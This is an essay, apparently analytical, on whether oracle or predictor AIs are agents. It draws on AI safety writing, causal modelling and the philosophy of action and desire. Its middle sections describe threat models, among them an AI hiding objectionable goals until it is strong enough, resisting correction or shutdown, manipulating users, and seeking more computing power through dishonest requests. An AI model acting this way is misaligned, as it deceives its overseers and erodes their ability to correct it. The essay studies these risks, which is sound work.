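# Does agency require causal intervention? Oracles, predictors and the risks attributed to AI agents

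## The argument and the terms it uses

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, such as whether a drug will work or a bank will fail. It has no robot arm, email account or money to spend. An agent, as a first approximation, is a system that selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about, as a chess program selects moves that lead to a win. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, so researchers have asked for some twenty years whether a very capable oracle could provide most of the benefits without the dangers. One argument for thinking it could is that an agent must intervene in the world and an oracle does not, so an oracle is not an agent and lacks whatever makes agents dangerous.

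Designers usually build an oracle around a predictor, a system that assigns probabilities to statements or to continuations of a text. A forecaster that puts the chance of a bank failing at 30 percent is a predictor, and so is a language model that estimates which word comes next.

### Oracles and tools

*Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. *Re: Passive AI* (2005), a mailing-list message Bostrom sent that December, gives some of the early reasoning. It seemed easier to Bostrom to specify a system that answers questions, within simple limits on what it may change along the way, than one that remakes the world as humanity would want on reflection. His sample instruction was to find the most accurate answer available in five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information,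 and to print it on ten pages. This oracle has a goal and makes changes, and Bostrom hoped that limiting those changes would make it safe. Michael Wilson, whose message Bostrom was answering, had already worried about such limits, because anyone who asks an oracle for a plan and then follows it lets the oracle optimise the world through a human.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that the idea would make AI much safer. Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a system needs goals even to decide how to think, because it has to pick the right answer out of an enormous space of wrong ones. In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, described a much more passive program that takes in data, updates a large probability distribution and halts, leaving people to inspect the result. Legg compared it to a very fancy file-compression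 program and saw no sense in which it would want anything, but accepted that it would be dangerous once people were involved.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", which counts answering as a way of acting. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. The LessWrong entry drops the exception and describes an oracle as having "no ability to act in the world". However, the same entry later reports a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser in which a goal-driven oracle is not causally isolated, because it has channels for questions and answers.

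Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what looks like a closely related idea. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity concerned with advanced AI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the idea goes back to a 2011 discussion with the programmer and donor Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best. Both a tool and an agent first calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including A and its probable results, and leaves the decision to the user.

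Karnofsky distinguished this from an oracle. The oracles then under discussion seemed to Karnofsky to be either agents in a box, driven by a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and restrained by force, or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would want nothing, and so would have no reason to trick anyone. Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), classified the tool under "planning Oracles". That label is right on the definition used here, because a tool's only output is an answer. But Karnofsky's distinction still holds, because two systems can have the same output channel and differ in whether anything inside them aims at an outcome.

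### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. An agent must be able to change the world by intervening in it.
2. An oracle changes nothing in the world.
3. So an oracle is not an agent.
4. The dangers that people attribute to AI agents arise from agency.
5. So an oracle does not pose those dangers.

Each premise has reputable supporters. For premise 1, Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives required any artificial intelligence to have "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Karnofsky quoted this definition as an example of the agent assumption, in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, likewise define agents as things that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They also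 tie the severe risks of AI closely to autonomous agents, which is premise 4. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, does the same when it refers to "distinctive risks arising from AI agency".

People usually leave premise 2 unargued. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, by Steven Byrnes, suggests a rule that contains a strict version of it: the most general systems may do nothing except output pixels onto a screen. Byrnes liked the rule because outside auditors might be able to check it, but has since added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects Byrnes's thinking. A commenter replied that an oracle under this rule could do nothing, since lighting a pixel alters voltages, the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the synapses of whoever is reading. The point about the reader is serious, though the one about voltages is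 pedantic.

Steps 1 to 3 are valid only if "change the world" has the same sense in both premises. They also shift slightly from what an agent must be *able* to do to what an oracle actually does. Step 5 follows only if agency is necessary for the dangers, which "arise from" does not ordinarily imply. Lung cancer arises from smoking, for example, but non-smokers also get it. Finally, the conclusion covers only the dangers of agents. An oracle could still be dangerous for other reasons, for example by truthfully telling a terrorist how to make a weapon.

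### Observing and intervening

Causal modelling makes "changes nothing" precise enough to test. In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each arrow marks a direct causal influence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, use the example of a Mr Jones, who can turn on a lawn sprinkler or leave it off. An arrow runs from the sprinkler to the greenness of the grass.

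Suppose a forecaster's operators ask it whether a bank will fail within the year. The bank's financial condition influences whether it fails. It also influences the forecast, because the forecaster uses the bank's accounts. If depositors read the forecast, it influences their withdrawals, which in turn influence whether the bank fails.

Observing a variable means learning its value without changing its causes. Intervening on it means setting its value from outside, which, in a causal graph, removes every arrow leading into the variable and keeps the arrows leading out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes setting X to the value x as do(X = x). In a book passage excerpted as *Intelligence requires agency* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell writes that however regularly Y follows X, the way to find out whether X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens.

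An invented example shows how much seeing a forecast can differ from setting it. One bank in five is weak, and the forecaster says "high risk" for exactly the weak ones. The forecasts are kept secret, so they cannot affect the banks. Weak banks fail half the time and sound banks 5 percent of the time, so the overall failure rate is 14 percent. Someone who sees a "high risk" forecast should expect that bank to fail with probability 50 percent, because only weak banks get that forecast. But if someone writes "high risk" on the forecast for a bank picked at random, that bank's chance of failing stays at 14 percent. In symbols, P(failure | forecast = high) is 0.50, while P(failure | do(forecast = high)) is 0.14.

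Suppose the forecasts are now published. A "high risk" forecast starts a bank run that raises the failure rate to 80 percent for weak banks and 30 percent for sound ones, while a "low risk" forecast changes nothing. Setting the forecast to "high" for a random bank now gives a failure probability of 40 percent (a fifth of 80 plus four fifths of 30), and setting it to "low" gives 14 percent. The 26-point difference is the effect of the forecast on the bank's probability of failure.

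An answer therefore has an effect on an outside variable Y if, for some pair of possible answers a and b, the probability of Y under do(answer = a) differs from its probability under do(answer = b). Premise 2 amounts to the claim that no such pair exists for an oracle, for any Y. This definition also deals with the commenter's point about voltages in most cases. If a computer warms the room by the same amount whichever answer it computes, the computer affects the room, but its answer does not.

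### Four forecasters

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what surrounds the machine. The same forecaster, down to the last parameter, can sit in quite different arrangements.

Suppose first that nobody reads the forecasts and no other machine uses them. The system is then an isolated oracle, meaning that nothing outside it depends on its answers. Premise 2 is true of such an oracle, but it is of no use to anyone. Engineers usually mean something much less strict by isolation, such as cutting a computer off from the internet. Bengio and colleagues note that a system isolated in that way, on a sandboxed computer, can still influence the world through its human operators.

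People who want an oracle generally want a consulted one, whose answers they read and act on. A regulator reads "high risk" and sends in inspectors, or depositors read it and withdraw their savings. The bank's fate now depends on the forecast, so premise 2 is false. But the bank's fate need not affect the forecaster. If the developers trained the forecaster only on records from before anyone could have read its output, and then froze it, the run on the bank does not affect its answers.

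The forecaster becomes an outcome-trained oracle if its developers compare each published forecast with what happened to the bank and adjust the forecaster accordingly, or if they keep whichever of several versions has the best record. An outcome-trained oracle is a consulted oracle whose training or selection depends on what happened after its answers went out. If a forecast of failure causes a run, and the run causes the failure, the forecast counts as a success. Nobody has asked the forecaster to bring banks down, but its training or selection now rewards forecasts for consequences they helped to produce.

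Finally, a program may replace the human reader. It asks the forecaster which transfer of funds would most improve the bank's chances, makes the transfer, reports the new balance in its next question, and asks again. This is an oracle in a loop. Bengio and colleagues describe such a conversion as a form of misuse, in which someone asks a non-agentic system what to do to reach a goal and keeps feeding it the observations that follow each action. Developers of commercial products do this deliberately. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that developers embed them in larger systems where a user supplies an objective, the model drafts a plan, and software carries it out, with updates from the environment. Because the results reach the oracle through its questions, even a forecaster with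 frozen parameters can respond to the effects of its last answer.

So "an oracle has no effects" is literally true only of the isolated oracle. People who say it of a consulted oracle may mean that the effects of its answers do not come back to shape it. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish influence, which is having consequences, from adaptation, which is behaving as one does because of those consequences. A sprinkler has influence because it makes the grass green. Mr Jones shows adaptation because he waters the lawn to make it green, and would probably stop if his grass did not need watering. The frozen forecaster with a wide readership has a lot of influence but does not adapt to the effects of its own forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues regard adaptation as the most important feature of goal-directed agents, and *Discovering Agents* bases its causal definition of agents on the same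 idea.

### How the dangers follow from goals

The main dangers in premise 4 are deception, manipulation of people, the pursuit of power, and resistance to correction or shutdown. The usual argument for expecting them starts from instrumental convergence, which Omohundro and Bostrom made prominent. The idea is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, even without malice.

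Staying in operation is the plainest example of an intermediate goal, because an agent that someone has switched off achieves nothing. Another is keeping one's final goal intact. Tarsney illustrates this with the stock example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If its developers changed it to want as few as possible, fewer paperclips would result, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist correction. Money, information and computing capacity also help with nearly any project, and Tarsney groups most of these intermediate goals under the heading of power. Deception and manipulation can be means to an agent's goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI weaker than the people around it would do well to hide a goal they would object to and seem cooperative until it no longer had to. An AI that still depended on human labour could pay people or sway public opinion.

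Tarsney states the core of this argument mathematically. An agent has a utility function u, which assigns each final outcome a number between 0 and 1, and it always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Each option opens up a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could still bring about by its later choices. The option's value is the expected utility of the best lottery in its set. If one option's set contains all of another's lotteries and more, the first option is at least as good for every possible u, because the best lottery in the larger set can't be worse than the best in the smaller one. Being able to do more therefore never hurts such an agent. Where neither set contains the other, predicting the agent's choice may require knowing its goals, and Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the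 options an agent might face. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer for those within reach of absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that existing arguments do not establish the third claim. Money would serve many of a person's goals, but someone who also cares about other people and the law would not necessarily rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Thorstad also argues that language models understand moral limits well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. Its answer is weak evidence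 of how a system would act, but Thorstad's main point does not depend on it. Tarsney, who defends the convergence claim in part, is also unsure how strong the whole argument for catastrophe is.

For the oracle argument, the size of the risk matters less than the derivation's starting point, which is a preference about how things turn out. If the bank forecaster had such a preference, say for a long record of correct forecasts, it could act on it through its answers alone. Gwern lists two means an oracle might use, manipulating its users into asking easy questions and changing the world to make it easier to predict. Legg's program, which updates a distribution and halts, has no such preference, so the derivation does not apply to it, however many people read its output.

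### Three components of agency

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a powerful predictor that is not an agent. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and divides agency into three components, each of which comes in degrees.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. Fornasiere and colleagues describe it as breaking a symmetry, since without a goal nothing favours one outcome over another. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed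 data as probable as possible, has no preference among its classes, but it acquires one if its designers give one class double weight. Intelligence, the remaining component, is skill at acquiring and using knowledge, and it includes memory and reasoning.

On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it combines intelligence, affordances and goals, and removing any one of them substantially lowers the risk. An intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect anything if it lacks affordances. If it has vast affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them for one purpose rather than another.

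Premise 1, that an agent must be able to change the world by intervening, and premise 2 both concern only affordances. Together they can show at most that an oracle scores low on this one component, and even that depends on the arrangement. An isolated forecaster has almost no affordances, but a forecaster that millions of depositors read has considerable ones, even though it only prints a number. The derivation of the dangers starts from goal-directedness, which neither premise concerns, so someone who wants to reach step 5 for a consulted oracle has to argue separately that it lacks goals.

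In LawZero's design, Fornasiere and colleagues restrict the predictor's affordances. But they expect people to use its predictions, which will then have consequences, so they also want a training process that gives the predictor no signal about those consequences.

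## Whether something that cannot act can be an agent

Premise 1 requires an agent to be able to change the world by intervening in it, which is close to the usual definition in philosophy. *Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. How much this definition supports the oracle argument depends on what counts as acting and on what it takes to have a capacity without using it.

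### The standard account of action

In a very broad sense, whatever causes a change acts, as acid acts on metal. Philosophers of action usually mean something narrower that ties action to intention, an account which in its modern form comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. If a woman comes home, switches on the light and so alerts a burglar, Anscombe and Davidson count this as a single event. She intended it under the description "switching on the light" but not "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the event was intentional under at least one description.

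In 1963 Davidson proposed the account of intentional action that has become standard. An event is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way and also make sense of it from the agent's point of view. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants to see the hall and believes that the switch will light it. This desire and belief together make her hand move. Many later philosophers add intention as a separate state, because they think desires and beliefs alone aren't enough for planning.

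Philosophers have found it hard to say what "in the right way" means. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to be rid of the weight of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves the climber so much that his hold loosens. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but the climber has not acted. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew driving to murder his uncle accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew has acted, since he drove the car, but he brought about the death he wanted by coincidence.

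On the standard account, the bank forecaster does not become an agent just because its published warning starts a run. If nothing inside it works like a desire or an intention, the run is merely an effect of the forecast, as a rush to buy coats might be an effect of a thermometer reading. Even a forecaster that preferred the bank to fail would resemble the nephew if that preference had no influence on how it calculated its forecasts.

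Philosophers dispute whether software can have desires and intentions at all. Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute them to anything whose behaviour we predict well by doing so, so on his view machines face no special obstacle. Realists about the mind also require internal states that actually represent the things desired and believed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it far from obvious that artificial systems have them. Davidson thought that such attitudes required linguistic competence and so belonged only to humans, but linguistic competence separates humans from machines less clearly now than it did in 1982.

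Some definitions of agency exclude oracles but don't help to show that they are safe. The 2009 account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues, which the encyclopedia describes, does not require mental states. It requires a system to regulate its own exchanges with its environment and to maintain itself through a metabolism. Bacteria meet these conditions, but no present machine does, so the definition excludes oracles for reasons unrelated to their being oracles. It also excludes a program that trades shares on its own initiative and hides its losses. The dangers that people attribute to AI agents would then have nothing to do with agency, and premise 4 would fail.

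### Having a capacity without using it

On the standard account, a being has the capacity to act if it is organised so that certain desires, beliefs and intentions would, if they occurred, cause the right movements in the right way. A sleeping person meets this condition. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Janet, who wants a yellow mango and is disposed to get one even when she is asleep, drugged or wants something else more.

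A prisoner also meets this criterion. Being locked in a cell removes nearly every opportunity to affect events outside it but doesn't change the prisoner's internal organisation. Nobody thinks that a person stops being an agent when imprisoned and becomes one again on release.

Full paralysis is a harder case. A paralysed woman's intention to raise her arm would not cause it to rise, so on a strict reading she fails the condition, at least for bodily actions. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, nevertheless calls such a person an incapacitated agent, and observes that paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that lead to no action. Milligan reaches this verdict by counting a disposition to try as a disposition to act. Volitionists reach it more directly, because they think willing is itself the basic kind of action, whether or not a limb moves. Most philosophers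 reject volitionism, partly because it assumes that agents have control without explaining how. A more modest defence of Milligan's verdict is that the injury lies between the intention and the muscle, so if surgeons repaired the nerve, the woman would raise her arm with the same wants and beliefs she has now.

An isolated oracle may be in much the same position as the prisoner. Suppose engineers take a program that has been buying and selling shares and disconnect every cable except the power supply. The program now changes nothing outside its box, so premise 2 is true of it. But it is intact, and it will trade again if someone reconnects the cables. It is as much an agent as the prisoner is. Step 3 does not follow, because a thing can have the ability that premise 1 requires without affecting anything. The argument works only for an oracle that lacks the ability itself.

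### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson described the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and fascinated by the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior", in a passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's philosophy blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018). They lack the necessary physiology and are not even disposed to behave. A Watcher might spend the morning hoping for rain and be delighted when it came, but nobody else could observe any effect of its mental life.

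Strawson was arguing against the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is still the most widely held theory of desire. If the Watchers are even conceivable, that theory is wrong. Strawson tied desire to pleasure and displeasure instead. He also thought the point might apply to real people, if a neurological injury could remove someone's dispositions to act but leave their feelings in place.

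Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend the dispositional view in *Desires Without Guises* (2017). Their main thesis, which Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 18* (2018) quotes, is that anyone who desires something is necessarily disposed to do what they think would help bring it about. The Watchers have no such dispositions, so Döring and Eker deny that they have desires. On the blog's reading, Döring and Eker also require that there be something the person can do to help bring about what they desire.

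As quoted, the added condition is weaker than that. It requires only that there be some type of act that the person does *not* believe to be useless. A Watcher who has never considered the matter does not believe that any act would be useless, and so meets the condition. The main thesis, not this condition, excludes the Watchers, and Strawson devised them to refute that thesis. Döring and Eker have therefore shown that their view is consistent, but they have given a reader who finds the Watchers conceivable little reason to change their mind.

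The added condition also has trouble with football fans. Someone watching a match at home may be sure that nothing they do will affect the result, and by the condition that person does not desire a win. Defenders of action-based theories sometimes reply that such attitudes are wishes and not true desires, but then the dispute starts to look like one about words. The blog Atheist Ethicist raises a different problem for a third condition, that nobody desires what they believe is already the case. If a woman wants God to exist, comes to believe that God does, and later loses that belief, this condition implies that her desire vanishes when she converts and reappears without explanation when she loses her faith. The blog compares a desire to a magnetic field, which does not disappear when someone breaks the compass.

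The same post objects that we would never have reason to attribute desires to the Watchers, because we attribute desires to explain and predict what people do, and the Watchers do nothing. That may be right about creatures whose insides we can't examine, but it is less persuasive about computers. Engineers can inspect a program's parameters and internal activity, and might find a preference that had never shown in its behaviour, though their methods are still imperfect.

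### Milligan's argument about triggers

Milligan gives an independent argument for Strawson's conclusion, based on what can trigger a disposition. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. A defender of the dispositional view can similarly say that a person who wishes the past had been different would act if they believed some action could change it. On this view, a person with a desire would always act under some condition, so no one can have a desire without a disposition to act.

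Milligan answers that allowing such broad triggers would give things far too many dispositions. He adopts Strawson's limit that the trigger for a thing's disposition may not include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals that make up a human body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would applaud if someone first assembled it into an opera-goer.

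Milligan adds that the trigger may not include a change in the agent's beliefs about what is desirable, or about which acts would bring about a desired outcome. Without a rule like this, Gandhi would have had a disposition to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to commit it if he had come to believe that it was desirable and the moment was right. A person who would act only after such a change has, at most, a disposition to acquire a disposition. Milligan cites Michael Smith as one of several commentators on Strawson who regard this distinction as a quibble. Milligan replies that it matters in ethics, because we blame people for the characters they have, not for ones they might have acquired.

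Milligan then uses a story about friendship to argue that desires without dispositions can be serious. Mr X has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. His friend Mr Y has no interest in the planet but wants X to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants the substance to be water. Y can do nothing to make it water, and he may be too calm even to fret about it. Yet his desire has what Milligan calls a borrowed seriousness, because he cares about X.

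The story is convincing, and it is easier to accept than the Watchers because Y is an ordinary person. The ban on changes in belief about means is more doubtful. Wanting something usually includes being ready to use whatever means turn up, even ones the person has not yet heard of. Someone who wants to get into a locked house will use the key under the mat once they learn it is there, and it would be odd to say that learning this gave them a new disposition. Still, Milligan needs the ban only for cases where there is no means to learn of, and it seems reasonable there.

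### Preferences in a sealed system

In *Wanting and Affect*, Neil Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, but sees no better reason to tie it to pleasure. Roughley's "Disaffected Weather Watchers" are a step closer to a machine, because they have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. On this view, the core of wanting is an attitude one could express by saying "let it be the case that it rains". Roughley thinks belief is the only capacity they cannot lose, because nothing can want rain without a conception of it raining.

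Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, which draws on neuroscience, has a similar implication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes it as the view that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The entry notes that, on this view, a creature that can neither move nor feel could have desires if it represents and learns in the right way, and that this is likely to seem outlandish. It seems less outlandish for software, which people routinely train by reward.

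So a being could arguably want things and be unable to do anything about them. Whether it would also have goals depends on what "goal" means. The Watchers meet only half of Fornasiere and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness, since they prefer some outcomes but have no behaviour that could favour them. This agrees with ordinary usage, in which a football fan on a sofa wants a win but does not have winning as a goal. The Watchers are not agents on the standard account either, since none of their desires or intentions would cause any movement. Wanting things is therefore not enough to make something an agent. The Watchers fall short because they cannot act on what they want, which supports premise 1.

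A sealed computer system that has preferences could be in either of two conditions, and nobody could tell which from outside. One program might score possible states of the weather and pass the scores to a routine that picks outputs, while its output cable leads nowhere. It would resemble the paralysed woman. Another might score the weather in the same way but have no routine that uses the scores to pick anything, and so resemble a Watcher. If someone connected their cables to a cloud-seeding aircraft, the first program would start making rain and the second would do nothing.

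Strawson's rule about triggers puts the boundary in the right place here. Connecting a cable only gives a system an opportunity to act, whereas writing the missing routine makes it an agent. This boundary is much easier to cross in software than in Strawson's story, where a Watcher would need muscles and nerves. The Watcher program needs only a short piece of code that tries the available outputs and picks the one with the best expected score. If someone builds a system with detailed preferences about the world and relies on its inability to act on them, another programmer could turn it into an agent with little extra work.

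Milligan's additional rule is less suitable for this purpose. Suppose the paralysed program has no information that its cable now leads to an aircraft, and would have to learn this before using it. By Milligan's standard, it has only a disposition to acquire a disposition to make rain. That may be a good reason not to blame the program, but the distinction matters little to an engineer deciding whether to connect the cable, because a program that will learn what its outputs do and then exploit them is nearly as dangerous as one that already has this information.

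### Whether thinking is acting

Strawson's Watchers are incapable of behaviour, but he did not rule out their doing mental arithmetic. Milligan notes that Strawson had in mind overt, public action, as opposed to working out a sum in one's head. If working out a sum is an action, a Watcher who does it on purpose can act and is therefore an agent, even though it cannot change anything outside its own head. A sealed oracle might be an agent on the same grounds.

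The standard account has some difficulty with mental action. To do something intentionally, a person must normally intend to do that very thing. But a thought is partly defined by its content, so to think intentionally that the answer is 152, a person would need a prior intention to think exactly that, and would therefore already have had the thought. Decisions raise the same problem, since nobody first intends to decide to have pasta and then decides to have it.

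Strawson argues in a 2003 paper, quoted at length in Seli's *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (2017), that we act when we set our minds to a problem, concentrate, or clear our heads to let ideas come. After that, we wait for thoughts that may or may not arrive. Strawson calls the process ballistic. Throwing a dart is an action, but the dart's entering the board is not a further action, and neither is the arrival of a thought. On this view, judging, deciding and most reasoning happen to us. Christopher Peacocke, by contrast, counts judging, deciding, calculating and reasoning as actions.

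Seli replies that Strawson's standard is too high. Someone who works out 1216 divided by 8 does not know beforehand that they will think "152", but they do intend to think of the number that answers the question. If they already knew that number, they would not need to calculate. Seli also argues that it does not matter if a process the person does not steer lies between the effort and the result. Such a process also lies between deciding to raise an arm and the arm going up, since nobody steers their own nerves and muscle fibres. By Strawson's test, raising an arm would not be an action, and very little would be. Seli proposes to treat the results of deliberate thinking as non-basic actions, meaning things that people do by doing something else.

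The comparison with the arm is hard to answer, and Strawson's own remark that much bodily movement is ballistic makes it harder. Strawson can still appeal to experience, because to him thinking feels like waiting. Seli doubts that this feeling is reliable and cites an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley. Pairs of people moved a cursor together around a screen showing about fifty objects and rated how far they had intended each stop. One member of each pair was a confederate who forced some of the stops. The other participant rated a forced stop as more intended when they heard the object's name one or five seconds before it than when they heard the name thirty seconds before. Seli suggests that if beliefs about timing can create a feeling of agency, a belief that thinking is passive could remove one. That is speculative as an explanation of Strawson's experience, and feelings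 would be of little use for deciding whether an oracle acts.

Alfred Mele's solution is easier to apply to machines. According to Mele, a person who deliberates needs only an intention to settle the question, not an intention to reach a particular decision. Making the decision is then intentional when described as settling the question, much as alerting the burglar was the woman's doing because she meant to switch on the light. Pamela Hieronymi thinks instead that settling a question is its own form of agency, with a kind of control unlike the voluntary control we have over our limbs.

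An oracle settles a question that a user gives it. If something inside the oracle plays the part of an intention to settle the question, then on Mele's account its computing is action. Strawson's view counts much less as action, but it would still allow for some if the oracle does something like setting its mind to a problem, for example by deciding which calculation to try next. A weighing scale also settles a question, but it has nothing that plays the part of an intention and does nothing like setting its mind to a problem.

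Joyce Chai and Peter Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* fits this picture fairly well. It lists seven capacities that agents have in varying degrees, from representing the environment to acting without outside control. Under goal-directedness, it includes the ability to direct internal resources, such as "cogitation", at a goal. But it notes that people don't typically consider AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to be an agent, because it takes no actions beyond predicting and categorising. On this view, predicting isn't enough to make something an agent, even if it counts as an action.

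### Choosing what to compute

Yudkowsky's argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* implies that a powerful oracle can't be like the weighing scale. To pick out a good answer to a hard question, the oracle has to choose efficient strategies, decide what information it needs, extract what matters from its data and perhaps improve its own code. Yudkowsky says people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who hears "What time is it?" says "7:30" without noticing any goal, although the reply depends on a complicated brain, the skill of turning the head, learned in infancy, and a watch they bought.

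The LessWrong entry on oracles extends the argument. It says that an oracle that selects correct beliefs over incorrect ones has the goal of holding correct beliefs, and that more computing power would help it do so. The oracle might therefore conclude that it could answer a question better by converting all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's post does not go this far, although one commenter claimed that a system that assembles accurate beliefs has the usual subgoal of acquiring resources.

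To the nearest minute, the hands of a watch can stand in 720 positions, and a good watch shows the right one all day. A program that sorts twenty names finds the one alphabetical order among about 2.4 billion billion possible orders. The optimisation that produced the watch took place in the workshop, and the watch itself does not try to acquire more springs, just as the program does not try to acquire a faster processor. A system can therefore select a rare correct result without having anything that deserves to be called a goal, and the entry is wrong to treat the goal as following by definition.

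Yudkowsky could reply that sorting follows a fixed recipe, and that no recipe exists for hard questions. This is plausible, and it means that a strong oracle probably does choose what to compute, as a chess program does when it examines one line of play more deeply because the others look hopeless. But such a program chooses only among computations, which isn't enough to support the claim about hardware.

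The gap is easier to see with symbols. Let B be the oracle's computing budget, C(B) the set of computations that fit within it, and A(c) the expected accuracy of the answer that computation c would produce. An oracle that chooses what to compute has this problem to solve:

maximise A(c) over all c in C(B), with B fixed.

Suppose the best method that fits into ten minutes has an 85 percent chance of giving the right answer, and a method that takes a hundred minutes has a 95 percent chance. If the budget is ten minutes, the oracle picks the first method. The second is not in C(B), so the oracle does not compare the two or count the difference in accuracy as a loss.

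Now let V(B) stand for the accuracy of the best computation that B allows, and suppose that the oracle can affect its budget through its output o, for example by printing a request for more machines. It might then face a different problem:

choose o to maximise V(B(o)).

Here the extra ten points count in favour of printing the request. A larger budget allows every computation that a smaller one does, and more, so V never falls as B rises. Tarsney uses the same reasoning to show that having more options never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility. An oracle given this second problem has a standing reason to seek more computing power, and if honest requests fail, it has a reason to consider dishonest ones.

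The first problem becomes the second only if the oracle treats its budget as something its outputs can influence and selects outputs for that influence. In his 2005 instruction, with its five-second limit, Bostrom tried to pose only the first problem. The instruction works as long as the system chooses only among computations. A system that chooses its outputs for their effects might treat the limit as an obstacle and interfere with the clock.

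An oracle's need for information blurs the boundary between computing and acting. Yudkowsky lists acquiring the necessary information among an oracle's subgoals. Looking up a figure in a stored database is just more computation, but asking the user a clarifying question or requesting a new experiment is an output chosen for its effect on a person. Designers will be tempted to allow both kinds of request because they improve the answers, and an oracle that chooses well among them is already doing something outside its box in order to answer correctly.

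Legg's proposed program, which updates a probability distribution and halts, avoids all this because it does not even choose what to compute. When the other commenter brought up resources, Legg asked why such a program would have the goal of acquiring any, and nobody in the exchange gave a convincing answer. Yudkowsky objected that a program so passive would either not be very intelligent or have to run other programs, some of which might have goals. When asked whether the program could infer Newton's laws, Legg guessed that a simple version could not, though a more elaborate one might approximate their effects in its predictions.

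Since that exchange in 2008, passive prediction has gone further than either of them seems to have expected. Chai and Railton describe most current AI systems as still essentially machines for predicting the next token (a word or part of one), yet able to generalise to new uses. However, developers now get much of the best performance by letting a model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Each line such a model writes changes what it computes next, so it chooses among computations, at least in the thin sense in which the chess program does. Yudkowsky was probably right that strong oracles would do this. Such a system could also come to want things outside itself, but that depends on how people build and train it, and the argument from computation alone does not show that it will.

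### What survives of premise 1

Premise 1 is too strong as written. A prisoner in a sealed cell is an agent with no opportunity to change the world outside, and if deliberate thinking is action, a being could be an agent without even the capacity to change it. But the examples of the Watchers and the watch suggest that something close to premise 1 is true. The strongest version that survives is that an agent must currently be organised so that what it favours would determine what it does whenever it has more than one option. Those options may include steps in its own thinking.

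The sleeper, the prisoner and the paralysed woman meet this condition. The thermometer and Legg's program do not, because they favour nothing. The Watchers do not meet it if they merely hope for rain, but a Watcher meets it by deciding to work out how likely rain is and going about it sensibly. An oracle that directs its own search for an answer also meets it, and is therefore an agent, though a very limited one, since its only activity is the calculation.

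This version requires only a weaker form of intervention. An agent must be able to set something, even if only its own next step, for the sake of what it favours. Premise 2 concerns what an oracle's answers change outside the oracle, so it does not bear on this requirement. A system can therefore meet the requirement even if it is a sealed oracle, or fail it even if it is a forecaster with millions of readers.

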